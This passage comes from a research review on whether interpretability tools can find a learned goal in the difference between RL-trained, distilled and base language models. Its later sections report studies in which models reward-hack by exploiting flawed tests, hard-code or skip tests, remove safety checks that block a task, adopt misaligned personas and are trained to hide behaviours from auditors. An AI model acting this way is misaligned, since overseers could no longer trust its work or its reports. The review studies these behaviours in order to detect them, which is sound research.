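RL can also make reflective words more common, as it did in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no traces to imitate. JustRL started from a student that had already copied a lot of reflection, and RL made its "Wait" features less active. Both results would make sense if RL pushed models toward reconsidering as often as is useful, but nobody has tested this on the two models together.

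### Whose traces the student imitates

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text, so results from it can't show whether ordinary distillation adds features. Yu and colleagues tested that separately by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with SFT on correct answers from Qwen3-4B-Base-GRPO, a somewhat larger base model trained with RL. This short "warm-up" usually comes before on-policy distillation, but they also examined the student right after it.

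The warm-up raised the student's average on the three maths competitions from 9.7% to 18.9%. It created no new features, as every feature in a crosscoder of the student before and after the warm-up had an NRN close to 0.5. The student did not acquire the teacher's features either. Before the warm-up, 24 features had an NRN above 0.8 in favour of the teacher, and afterwards 25 did.

The warm-up changed how often the student used its existing features. Features for "Wait", "Alternatively" and "But" fired less often, and one for laying out a plan step by step fired more often. Other large changes involved mathematical notation and the format of the conversation. Many of these changes were in the same direction as those from on-policy distillation, but about half as large on average. The warm-up also made changes that on-policy distillation alone did not.

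The changes contributed to the student's accuracy. Adding them to a student without the warm-up raised its score, and removing them from a student that had gone through both stages lowered its average from 21.9% to 19.2%. Removing changes that Yu and colleagues had assigned to the wrong features did not lower the average.

The warm-up result seems to contradict the many new features that Shi and colleagues found after SFT. The two experiments differed in several ways:

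| | Shi and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Qwen3-4B-Base or Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
| Source of the traces | Qwen3-32B | An RL model trained from Qwen3-4B-Base |
| Training examples | Correct traces for up to 47,000 problems | 704 |
| Weights trained | All | A low-rank adapter |
| Crosscoder | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
| SFT-specific features | Many | None |

Yu and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the traces. Their teacher was an RL model built on a small base model from the student's family. If RL mostly changes how a model uses its existing features, the teacher's text should require few features that a similar student lacks. A much larger teacher such as Qwen3-32B may write text that the student can't predict well with its existing features. This explanation would fit the experiments on forgetting, in which SFT on text from an RL run preserved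 old abilities almost as well as RL did.

The amount of training is an equally plausible explanation. The SFT learning rate was the same in both experiments, but the warm-up used only 704 traces and restricted each update to a low rank, which limits how much a model can change. The L1 penalty could also account for some of the new features. An experiment could separate these explanations by training one student on 704 traces from Qwen3-32B and another on 47,000 from the RL model, then using the same crosscoder for both.

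Until someone does this, the claim that distillation creates new features is supported at most for long training on text from a teacher not closely related to the student. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models were trained this way, but a student taught by a closely related RL model may look much like its teacher.

### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

If RL mostly changes when a model uses its existing abilities, a base model should be able to reason like an RL model once it is given a signal for what to do at each point. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They tried to rebuild the trained model by adding a few simple parts to its base model, rather than searching for features that differ. The latest version of their paper appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

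They began by sorting each reasoning model's sentences into types. They averaged the activations within each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages, with only 5 to 15 features in the final versions. Each feature became a category, which another language model named from examples. The categories for one model included calculating, breaking a problem into parts and generating candidate answers.

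For each category, they then trained a steering vector, a vector added to a model's activations to produce a behaviour. They ran the base model on the reasoning model's text and found the tokens where the two models predicted different next words. Training adjusted the vectors so that adding the right one made the base model more likely to predict the reasoning model's word. A small network learned how strongly to apply each vector.

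The resulting hybrid generates text one token at a time, and both models process all the text so far. If they predict the same next token, the hybrid outputs it. If their predictions differ, the autoencoder selects a category from the reasoning model's activations, the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, and the base model generates the token. The reasoning model therefore influences when to steer, in which direction and how strongly, but the token always comes from the base model.

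Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models the hybrid closed. The four RL models belong to the Open-Reasoner-Zero series, whose developers trained them by RL directly from raw pretrained models. The four distilled models are from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series. QwQ-32B went through SFT and then RL. The last column below averages the results of three maths tests, and the other figures are for one of them, a set of 500 problems:

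| Base model | Training | Base score | Hybrid score | Reasoning model's score | Tokens steered | Average share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | RL | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 5.9% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RL | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 4.9% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 5.9% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 12.2% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 12.0% | −2% |
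| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 12.5% | −3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distillation | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 12.9% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 23.4% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 22.7% | 20% |

The hybrids closed an average of 76% of the gap for the RL models. Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for distillation, but that average includes QwQ-32B, and the four distilled models alone average about 8%. The paper's classification of QwQ-32B has changed, since an earlier abstract counted five RL models and four distilled ones. QwQ-32B's result resembles those of the distilled models, perhaps because a comparison with the raw base model includes everything the first stage of SFT changed.

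From these results, Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. In the abstract of an earlier version, they claimed that reasoning models in general exploit existing capabilities.

Randomizing parts of the hybrid in two RL pairs showed which ones mattered. The full method closed about 77% of the gap on two tests. Choosing a random category at each point reduced this to 20–28%. Replacing the learned vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random positions closed 28% of the gap in the larger model and harmed the smaller one. The choice of operation therefore matters, and steering doesn't help merely by disturbing the model.

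### Whether the hybrid separates timing from new skills

The size of the change could explain part of the contrast between RL and distillation, because a few steering vectors can reproduce a small change more easily than a large one. The smallest RL model scored 9 points above its base model on the 500 problems, while the distilled Llama model scored 62 points above its base. Among the RL models, the hybrids closed less of the gap for the two larger models, where the gap was wider.

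The three models trained from Qwen2.5-32B allow a fairer comparison. On the 500 problems, the RL model scored about 35 points higher than the base model, and the distilled model about 37 points higher. The hybrid closed 60% of the gap for the RL model and 15% for the distilled one. Because the two models' accuracy gains were similar, the size of the gain can't explain this difference.

The amount of changed text might still explain the distilled model's low recovery. The hybrid steers wherever the two models disagree, which happened on 12% of tokens for the RL model and 23% for the distilled one. A distilled model copies its teacher's wording and habits along with its reasoning, so it disagrees with the base model in more places and for more reasons. Fifteen vectors may not cover all these differences, even if the base model has every operation it needs. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge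 that the low recovery could come from limits in how they trained the vectors. Their result is good evidence that RL relies on operations already available in the base model, but weaker evidence that distillation creates new ones.

In one problem, the hybrid built from the 32B RL model had to find the largest value of |a| + |b| + |c| given that ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. It first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, then tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1 and got the correct answer, 17. The unsteered base model got the problem wrong. Six categories steered the hybrid on this problem, and none has a name that refers to checking. The base model may have produced the doubt itself once steering had started it on a suitable line of reasoning.

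### What makes a distilled model write "Wait"

Some of the first features that researchers found in distilled reasoning models were linked to reflection. In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) trained crosscoders on three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models and their base models. The features most specific to the distilled models included some for self-reflection and for checking calculations. Adding one feature's direction to the activations made a distilled model reason at great length about "What is 5-1?", while adding another direction made its reasoning short and confident.

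Baek and Tegmark also removed features that fired often on words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "But". This made the words less likely in the distilled models but had little effect on the base models. They took this as evidence that the features cause reasoning only after distillation. However, they removed only features with an NRN above 0.5, which by definition contribute more to the distilled model, so some of the contrast results from how they selected the features. The crosscoders also used a kind of sparsity penalty that can make shared features look new. The study is therefore stronger evidence that these features influence a distilled model's style than that distillation created them.

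Hu and colleagues, who developed transcoder adapters, traced the same behaviour in more detail in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Their adapter has about 229,000 features, and they had a language model sort a sample of 7,000. About 48% concerned general language, 37% technical subjects such as maths and code, and only 8.6% were directly related to reasoning behaviour. These counts don't measure how much each group contributes to accuracy, but they suggest that much of what the student learned was not a way of reasoning.

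To find out what produces "Wait", Hu and colleagues examined a problem that asks for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The model had correctly found the bases 21 and 49 and written that their sum was 70, and its most likely next word was "Wait". The researchers then calculated how much each token and each adapter feature contributed to that prediction.

Most of the contribution to "Wait" came from features that directly make words like it more likely. These depended partly on other features that fire only on formatting tokens in the prompt, such as the marker that opens the model's reasoning. Those tokens indicate a setting where such words are common. The graphs showed no meaningful contribution from the number 70 or from features for verification or uncertainty. If the model were checking its answer, the number should have contributed, or perhaps those features.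 The graphs looked similar when the model wrote "Wait" in the middle of a derivation.

Researchers identified 4,812 features that promote hesitation words and 811 that respond to the format of the prompt. Together these make up 2.4% of the adapter. Removing both groups reduced "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per thousand tokens and shortened the average response from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens. A model with the base model's MLPs almost never hesitated, but adding both groups to it raised the rate of "wait" to 8.2 per thousand tokens. Changing either group alone had much less effect, and changing even 50,000 random features had less effect than changing these 5,623.

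Most of the hesitation was unnecessary. On three of four tests, removing the features more than halved the length of the responses without lowering accuracy. On the 2025 AIME, the hardest of the maths tests, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%, so some of the hesitation may be useful on difficult problems. Suppressing the same features in the distilled model itself also shortened its responses, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy.

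This is close to what one would expect if the model imitated the appearance of checking without the reason for it. However, the method doesn't explain changes in attention, which the model could use to compare a new result with earlier steps. The base model's own computation could also contribute to the decision, since the graph treats it only as a link between the features. Hu and colleagues found that the hesitation features draw mainly on representations the base model already had, which is some evidence against the idea that distillation adds entirely new operations.

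No comparable study traces "Wait" in a model trained by RL alone. Such a model might produce the word in response to an error, because hesitation that never changes a wrong answer earns no extra reward. It might also produce the word out of habit, because reward strengthens everything in a successful answer, including needless pauses.

### Style, timing and outcomes

To count as goal-related, a change has to represent an outcome and steer the model's choices towards it in different situations. The features for "Wait" influence choices, but the ones traced so far represent a word to write and the kind of text it belongs in. A model could use them without any information about whether its answer is correct. The features for planning, notation and conversation format also concern style.

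The 50 and 16 features that Shi and colleagues found come closer to resembling a goal, because they seem to affect answers in several subjects. But the researchers don't identify what these features represent. A feature for "choose one of the listed options" could pass all their tests, as could one for "find the correct answer", and only the latter would resemble a goal.

The timing of operations is a more promising place to look. A model would make better decisions about whether to calculate, try another approach or stop if it tracked whether its work was leading to a correct result. But it could also do fairly well with many local habits, such as checking after every long calculation. Venhoff and colleagues' hybrids can't show which of these the RL model does, because they take their timing from a complete copy of it running alongside the base model. If RL had given that model a goal, the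 hybrid would follow the resulting decisions without revealing how the model made them.

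## Whether a goal can be found in the difference

Anyone searching for a goal in a trained model needs a definition that separates one from a collection of useful habits.

### What would count

A goal-related change is a difference between a trained model and its base model that represents an outcome and causally steers the model's choices towards that outcome in varied situations. A direction that makes answers longer steers choices but doesn't represent an outcome. A direction that predicts whether an answer is correct represents an outcome, but the model may never use it. A direction that improves choices only on multiple-choice tests may reflect only skill with that format.

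Suppose a model writes programs and an automatic checker rewards those that pass its tests. A feature for "Wait", like the ones that Hu and colleagues traced to formatting tokens, would be just as active whatever the checker accepted. A feature for "this answer will pass the checker" would be active on two very different programs if both would pass, but not on a program that failed because of a single wrong character.

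Even that feature might be only a prediction. A student can know which answers an examiner accepts and still write something else. The prediction is part of a goal only if it affects which program the model submits.

| | Feature for "Wait" | Prediction that a program will pass | Goal of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it depends on | Formatting and nearby words | What the checker accepts | What the checker accepts |
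| What it changes | The next word | What the model answers when asked about the checker | Which program the model submits |
| Effect of removing it | Fewer pauses | Worse predictions | Less preference for programs that pass, with programming skill intact |

### Sub-goals that come from the prompt

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) located something close to a short-term goal inside a language model. They took their criteria from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning, and counted an internal state as a goal if it formed before the action, allowed different means of carrying it out, and persisted until the action was complete.

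Researchers gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct prompts that listed two to four coding tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads whose combined output carries the next task. To read this output, they added it to a separate run of the same model and asked which operation was in progress. The model's description was right more than 90% of the time when the output came from three tokens before the code for a task began. When they added the same output to unfinished C++ code instead of Python, the model usually carried out the same task in different words and syntax.

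The model seems to keep rereading the list in the prompt and comparing it with the code so far, rather than holding the task in memory as it writes. When the researchers made 250 heads read a different list partway through, the model switched to the next task on that list about 94% of the time.

These goals came from the prompt, and the researchers compared runs of one model rather than a model before and after training. A goal acquired in training would not be listed in the prompt for the model to reread, so it would have to come from the weights. Training might also keep the same heads and change only what they attend to. The trained model and its base would then use the same components to pursue goals, and a search for new ones would find nothing.

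### Hidden behaviours learned by imitation

Auditing experiments test whether an investigator can discover a trait that researchers deliberately trained into a model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country.

None of these models learned its behaviour by being rewarded for outcomes. Half learned it by imitating conversations in which a version of Claude acted out the behaviour, and the other half trained on 40,000 invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either SFT or the preference method KTO. Imitating the conversations is close to distillation, although they contained chat replies rather than long reasoning traces.

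The investigator was another language model, which could make ten guesses about each target. With ordinary conversation alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which generated many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or change activations helped most with models that had learned from documents and were then trained with SFT not to confess, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models that had learned from conversations, success stayed at about 34%. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any model.

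A behaviour may be easier to find after training on documents because the documents describe it in words. Conversations only demonstrate it, and a reward is even less explicit because it is just a number. A goal learned by RL could therefore be at least as hard to find as one learned from conversations, but the benchmark contains no models that would test this. Its tools also examine the trained model without subtracting the starting model.

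An investigator can succeed in an audit without reading anything from the activations. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), investigators without internal access more often caught the models that mentioned their planted bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. *Pando* (2026) compares internal methods with prompting alone and finds that prompting does at least as well when models explain their behaviour faithfully. Internal methods are therefore most useful for goals that a model does not disclose, and researchers need to test them on models that don't reveal their goals.

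### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Subtracting the starting model's activations from the trained model's can reveal a lot when the training was narrow. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025) examined 33 models, each fine-tuned on a single subject or behaviour. The training texts included false facts about baking, risky financial advice and number sequences that made a model favour cats. None of the fine-tuning used RL.

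The researchers ran each model and its starting model on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into words and also added them to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote. With these added, the baking model turned unrelated requests into recipes. An investigator with these results and five questions identified the broad subject of training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an investigator with 50 questions but without the results.

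Such a trace is a nearly constant vector that appears even on unrelated text, and CKA does not detect this kind of change. CKA can therefore be high after RL even when the trace is readable.

However, the researchers warn that these traces are artificially strong. Every training text shared a theme, so a model could lower its loss by representing that theme all the time. When they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, the investigator could no longer reliably identify even the subject. Training on broad chat data left little or no trace.

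It is also easier to identify the subject of the training from the traces than its aim. Even with access to the traces, the investigator described the training accurately and in detail for only 30% of the models. If RL on maths problems left a similar trace, it might well represent "mathematics" rather than "reach the correct answer".

### Persona features

Persona features are more like a goal because they influence behaviour in many situations. Researchers found them while studying emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad examples from one narrow area gives harmful answers in others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used SFT to train GPT-4o on incorrect advice. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice told them to rob a bank.

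To find the cause, they trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They applied it to the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked its 2.1 million features by how much their activation increased. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that best controlled the misalignment. The strongest feature responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to ordinary GPT-4o made the model give harmful answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

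The OpenAI team also produced emergent misalignment with RL. They trained versions of o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. These models gave harmful advice in other areas too, and some wrote in their reasoning that they were adopting a "bad boy persona". A reward conveys much less information than a written example, so the researchers suggest that training drew on a representation the model already had. But they had built their autoencoder for GPT-4o, so the evidence for o3-mini comes from its answers and written reasoning, not its activations.

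They also compared two models that had learned reward hacking, earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the task. GPT-4o learned it by imitating 6,000 programs that altered, skipped or hard-coded tests. A model in the o3-mini family learned it through RL and was cheating on about 80% of problems by the end. Both models more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools they didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that blocked a task.

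In the GPT-4o version, the toxic persona feature was more active than in a version that hadn't learned to hack. The researchers also found that strengthening a feature for deception or one for descriptions of crimes increased the bad behaviour. Reward and imitation had produced similar behaviour, but the researchers compared features only in the model that learned by imitation. Comparing features in both models would still not have isolated the effect of the training method, because GPT-4o and o3-mini differ in other ways.

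Later work supports the view that such features exist before the harmful training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open-weight models before and after fine-tuning on misaligned data. Features for manipulation, deception and sarcasm became stronger, while features for safety and the assistant's identity became weaker. Strengthening individual features in an aligned model caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned. The pretraining documents most closely linked to these features contained stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the relevant directions before training any misaligned model and compares their effects with those of random directions.

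A persona feature affects choices in many settings, but it represents a type of speaker rather than an outcome. A model playing a villain may recommend fraud to one user and violence to another without pursuing any single goal. It could still acquire aims from the character, and then the clearest internal sign of a goal might be a representation of the character rather than of the aim. A stronger persona feature therefore doesn't show whether the model has acquired a goal.

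### Reward hacking learned through RL

The closest evidence about a goal learned by reward comes from *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026), which trained seven open models with GRPO on programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests as the reward. There were three ways to pass these tests without solving the problem, one of which was to return an object that compares equal to anything. A fuller set of tests measured whether the program worked. The models saw only the problem statement, so they had to learn from reward what the incomplete tests would accept, aided by what they already knew about testing software.

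In their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, the share of programs that really worked peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%. Hacking rose to about 65%. Throughout training, the researchers also showed the model a fixed set of finished programs and asked whether each program solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might be exploiting them. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5.

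To look for the same information in the activations, they recorded the residual stream just before the model answered. For each question, they calculated a direction at step 200:

direction = average activation for answers scoring 4 or 5 − average activation for answers scoring 0 or 1

They then measured how far the activations at earlier checkpoints lay along this direction. All three kinds of information appeared before hacking became common:

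| Ability | Step at which it appeared in activations | Step at which it appeared in answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a program solves the problem | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting whether the tests will accept it | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining how it exploits the tests | 96 | 103 |

Sustained hacking began at about step 164. On held-out programs, the direction for predicting acceptance ranked a high-scoring example above a low-scoring one 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

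These results alone show only that the model could answer questions about the tests, so the researchers also removed all three directions from its activations. This lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did. The model's accuracy on programming without the flawed tests fell only from 61% to 59%, so the drop in hacking was not simply due to a loss of programming ability. Removing the three directions also reduced the number of programs that passed the flawed tests but only partly solved the problem. This would be expected if the directions helped the model satisfy the tests by any means, not just through one trick.

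Beigi and colleagues next changed the reward partway through training. When they closed two of the three loopholes, the model moved to the remaining one, which then accounted for 85% to 91% of its hacks. It got better at explaining that loophole 12 to 17 steps before it started using it more. A model with the goal of passing the tests would adapt in this way, but the model was still learning from reward, so RL could also have strengthened whichever habit was still rewarded.

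Switching to a reward for programs that really worked cut hacking from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. Yet on about 73% of the fixed hacks, the model could still recognise the failure, predict that the tests would accept it and explain why. After the flawed reward was restored, sustained hacking resumed in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

The model therefore kept its knowledge of the loopholes even when it had almost stopped using them. The researchers' measurement is best described as capturing a prediction that the model can use to pursue reward, not the pursuit itself. The mechanism connecting that prediction to the choice of program must have changed when the reward changed, but nobody has located it. The model might have the goal of getting reward under any rule, or it might have relearned to write honest programs while keeping its knowledge of the loopholes.

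The study doesn't include a distilled model. A student trained to imitate the hacking programs and the reasoning behind them might develop the same three directions. The model also seems to have had some of this knowledge without much hacking, because random rewards lowered the combined score from 74% towards about 15%, the level the researchers associate with honest behaviour. RL may have strengthened an existing ability, as their summary suggests.

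Two other studies suggest that representations of cheating can predate a given RL run and are not confined to one task. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports an RL experiment in which a model could earn full reward by reading a forbidden file. Adding a training signal based on an internal representation reduced the cheating to 0.4% or less. The signal worked even when it came from a reference model that was frozen during the RL run, and this version produced the highest rate of honest solutions, 71%. A useful representation of the cheating therefore didn't have to develop during that run.

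*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) finds directions that distinguish reward hacking from honest work in programming tasks. Steering with these directions also reduced reward hacking in tasks written in ordinary language. We would expect this transfer if the directions represented a goal, but also if they represented a general concept of cheating. The paper studies how to control models in use and doesn't compare models trained by reward with models trained by imitation.

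### Tool use and political values

A single feature can have a large effect on an RL model without resembling a goal. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by RL to call external tools. It used a dedicated-feature crosscoder, which reserves part of its dictionary for each model. Amplifying one of the RL model's reserved features to 32 times its normal activation raised the share of prompts on which the model chose the right tool by 65 percentage points.

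The effect is large, although the test had only 40 prompts. The most distinctive features in the RL model's part of the dictionary respond to the template of a tool call, so they're closer to a feature for "Wait" than to one for a successful result. The shared features also carried information about tools. Strengthening 38 of them worked almost as well, raising the share by 62.5 points.

Features that look more like values have come from models made by different companies. Besides the Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, Jiralerspong and Bricken found narrower Qwen features for the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong, and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening the Llama feature turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority, but the feature had almost no effect when they translated it into Qwen's activations.

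These features steer what a model asserts, but nobody has shown that they represent an outcome the model tries to bring about. Their origin is also unknown, since the models differ in pretraining data, architecture and every later stage of training. The researchers found a similar Communist Party feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model built on Qwen3-8B. That feature could have come from the Qwen model or from DeepSeek's later training, and a comparison with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B can't show which.

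The search is somewhat unreliable. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all five crosscoders trained on Llama and Qwen with different settings or random seeds, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in four and the narrower Chinese features in only two or three. A goal may be real even if it doesn't appear in every crosscoder, so a single failed search isn't good evidence that a model has no goal.

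### Whether a small change is easier to search

The argument for optimism is that RL changes a model less than ordinary distillation does, so researchers have less to search. In the student that Yu and colleagues trained by on-policy distillation from JustRL, the firing rate of roughly 270 features changed noticeably, few enough for a researcher to read a description of each. Beigi and colleagues' results are also encouraging, because removing only three directions substantially reduced a behaviour that the model had learned through RL.

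But a small change can also be hard to detect. The students' activations before and after on-policy distillation differed by 7% to 12% of their length, or about 0.5% to 1.4% when squared, whereas the crosscoder failed to reconstruct roughly a quarter of the variance in one set of students. Errors shared by both models cancel when a researcher compares them, so the search isn't hopeless, but the crosscoder could still miss the entire effect of training.

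The successful searches also had advantages that real audits may lack. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they already knew what the misbehaviour was, had prompts that produced it and compared models before and after brief, narrow training. Beigi and colleagues built the loopholes themselves. When a developer trains a model with RL on many subjects, the goal may be unknown and its effects may be mixed with thousands of useful changes.

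A goal might be found in the difference even if RL mostly changes how a model uses existing features. The studies of persona features and cheating support the view that RL mostly reuses features, as do the crosscoder comparisons in which RL added few features or none. The persona features were already in GPT-4o, and Wang and colleagues found them by looking for features that had become more active. Reuse is a serious problem for a search that looks only for model-specific features, but much less so for one that measures how much each feature is used.

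A goal spread over many small shifts would be harder to find. Suppose a model has a 12% chance of exploiting a flawed test. Its log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of exploiting the test divided by the chance of not exploiting it) are about −2. If training changes 100 features so that each adds 0.02 to the log-odds, the total rises by 2 and the chance becomes about 50%. Yet none of the 100 features would stand out in a ranking.

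The same small changes might still add up to one clear direction. If a researcher has labelled examples of exploiting and honest behaviour, the difference between the average activations on the two sets combines all 100 contributions. Beigi and colleagues built their directions in a similar way. Labelled examples therefore help most with the spread-out changes that a feature-by-feature search misses. But someone has to suspect a goal before they can label examples of it, so this method can't reveal a goal nobody has thought of.

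Existing experiments don't settle how widely a learned goal is spread. If the model was hacking at its maximum rate of about 65% when Beigi and colleagues removed the three directions, a 26-point fall would leave more than half of the hacking in place. The rest might depend on many other small changes, or on backup routes that carry the same information. Sen Sharma and colleagues found such redundancy for goals given in the prompt. When they stopped the 122 heads from reading the tasks, the model still carried out most of the tasks, and its performance dropped sharply only when they blocked 250 heads.

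The evidence supports a limited version of each argument. Researchers can find internal changes that influence a behaviour they already know about, even when the features involved existed before the training. They haven't shown that they can discover an unknown goal from the difference between an RL model and its base.

### No result for matched models

A limited search of research preprints found no study that has located a goal-related difference between an RL model and a distilled model that are otherwise matched. Relevant work may exist elsewhere, including inside AI companies.

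Each existing study lacks part of the comparison, so the missing result is not evidence that the two kinds of model have the same goals. Shi and colleagues trained RL and distilled models from the same starting point on the same questions, but they looked for features that improve accuracy and didn't establish whether any of them represents an outcome. Beigi and colleagues looked for a representation of what would earn reward, but only in models trained by RL. The OpenAI team had a reward-hacking model trained by each method, but the two started from different models, and the team compared features only in the one trained by imitation.

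## Tests that would tie a difference to a goal and to the training route

Suppose a researcher compares an RL model with a distilled one and finds a feature, active only in the RL model, that seems to represent "this answer will pass". The feature could be noise in the dictionary, an accident of one training run, a result of differences in the models' training text, or a learned pattern that has little to do with the outcome. Ruling these out takes several checks, which work best in a set order because a later check is hard to interpret if an earlier one has failed.

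### Comparing models that should not differ

The simplest check is a null comparison, in which the researcher runs the whole analysis on two models trained the same way. Two RL runs can share a base model, questions and settings and differ only in their random seed, which affects the order of the questions and the answers the model samples. Two distilled runs can differ only in the order of their traces. If the analysis finds as many differences between the two RL runs as between an RL run and a distilled one, the researcher has no reason to attribute the differences to the training route.

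Large dictionaries produce many false differences even when the error rate is low. For example, if a test wrongly marks one shared feature in a thousand as different, a crosscoder with 32,768 features would show about 33 differences between two models that have none. If the errors were independent, chance alone would produce 40 or more in about one comparison in eight, so finding 40 between an RL model and a distilled one would be weak evidence of a real difference. Errors in real dictionaries are probably not independent, which would make the count vary more, so researchers need to measure the false-positive rate with null comparisons.

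Two RL runs may differ because one happens to discover a shortcut that the other never samples. A feature for that shortcut would be a real difference between the models, but not one that RL reliably produces. The number of training runs therefore matters more than the number of features. If a feature appears in all three RL models and in none of three distilled ones, the probability that the three models with the feature would all be RL models by chance is 1 in 20. With four of each, it is 1 in 70.

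A limited search found no published crosscoder comparison of two reasoning models that differ only in seed. The nearest evidence comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known behaviour in order to test tools on them. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained models to believe false facts about baking cakes, then repeated the training twice with the examples in a different order. Their interpretability tools' scores varied much less between the repeats than between training methods. But the tools generally scored poorly on the cake models, which left little room for variation, and none of these runs used RL.

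A researcher can also build a null comparison without training another model. Yu and colleagues tested whether any disturbance of the same size would produce the similarity between the feature changes from SFT and from on-policy distillation. When they rotated the SFT model's activation changes to a random direction, the slope relating the two sets of changes fell from 0.46 to −0.03. This control rules out an artefact of the measurement, but it can't show how much two training runs would differ by chance.

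### Retraining the dictionary

Training a second crosscoder on the same models with a new seed tests whether the result depends on the seed. Most of the evidence on how much the result changes comes from sparse autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two of them on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same data in the same order. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, and counted the pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the encoder vectors and between the decoder vectors (1 means the vectors point the same way). By this measure, 42% of the features were shared. The figure was 30% for an autoencoder with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B.

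Smaller dictionaries are more stable across seeds. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8% of features matched in a dictionary of 512, but only 54.5% in one of 32,768. The 15 categories that Venhoff and colleagues used to sort the sentences of a 7B RL model matched in 93.3% of cases on average. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found only about 22,000 stable features in a dictionary of a million for Gemma 3 4B. Many features may therefore depend on the seed in a dictionary detailed enough to separate "find the correct answer" from "choose one of the options".

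A feature with a clear meaning may not reappear when the dictionary is retrained with a different seed. Paulo and Belrose found one feature with only one of two seeds that responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would fire. Features that do reappear can still be misclassified, because an error built into the training objective can recur with every seed. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of features active, yet in crosscoders the same penalty makes shared features look new. Retraining the dictionary therefore can't replace comparing two models trained in the same way.

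Much of the instability may come from autoencoders dividing up the same information differently. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The unstable features tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation, and removing them did little harm to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable features. Although the unstable features rarely recurred individually, together they covered much the same set of directions each time.

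Before dismissing a candidate for a goal that disappears with a new seed, the researcher should check whether several features in the new dictionary span the old direction. Claims of absence should be checked just as carefully. Yu and colleagues trained their crosscoders with one seed, so their finding that the RL model JustRL dominated no features has not been repeated with another dictionary. They also used 32,768 features, the size at which the two studies of autoencoders found matches for only about half of them.

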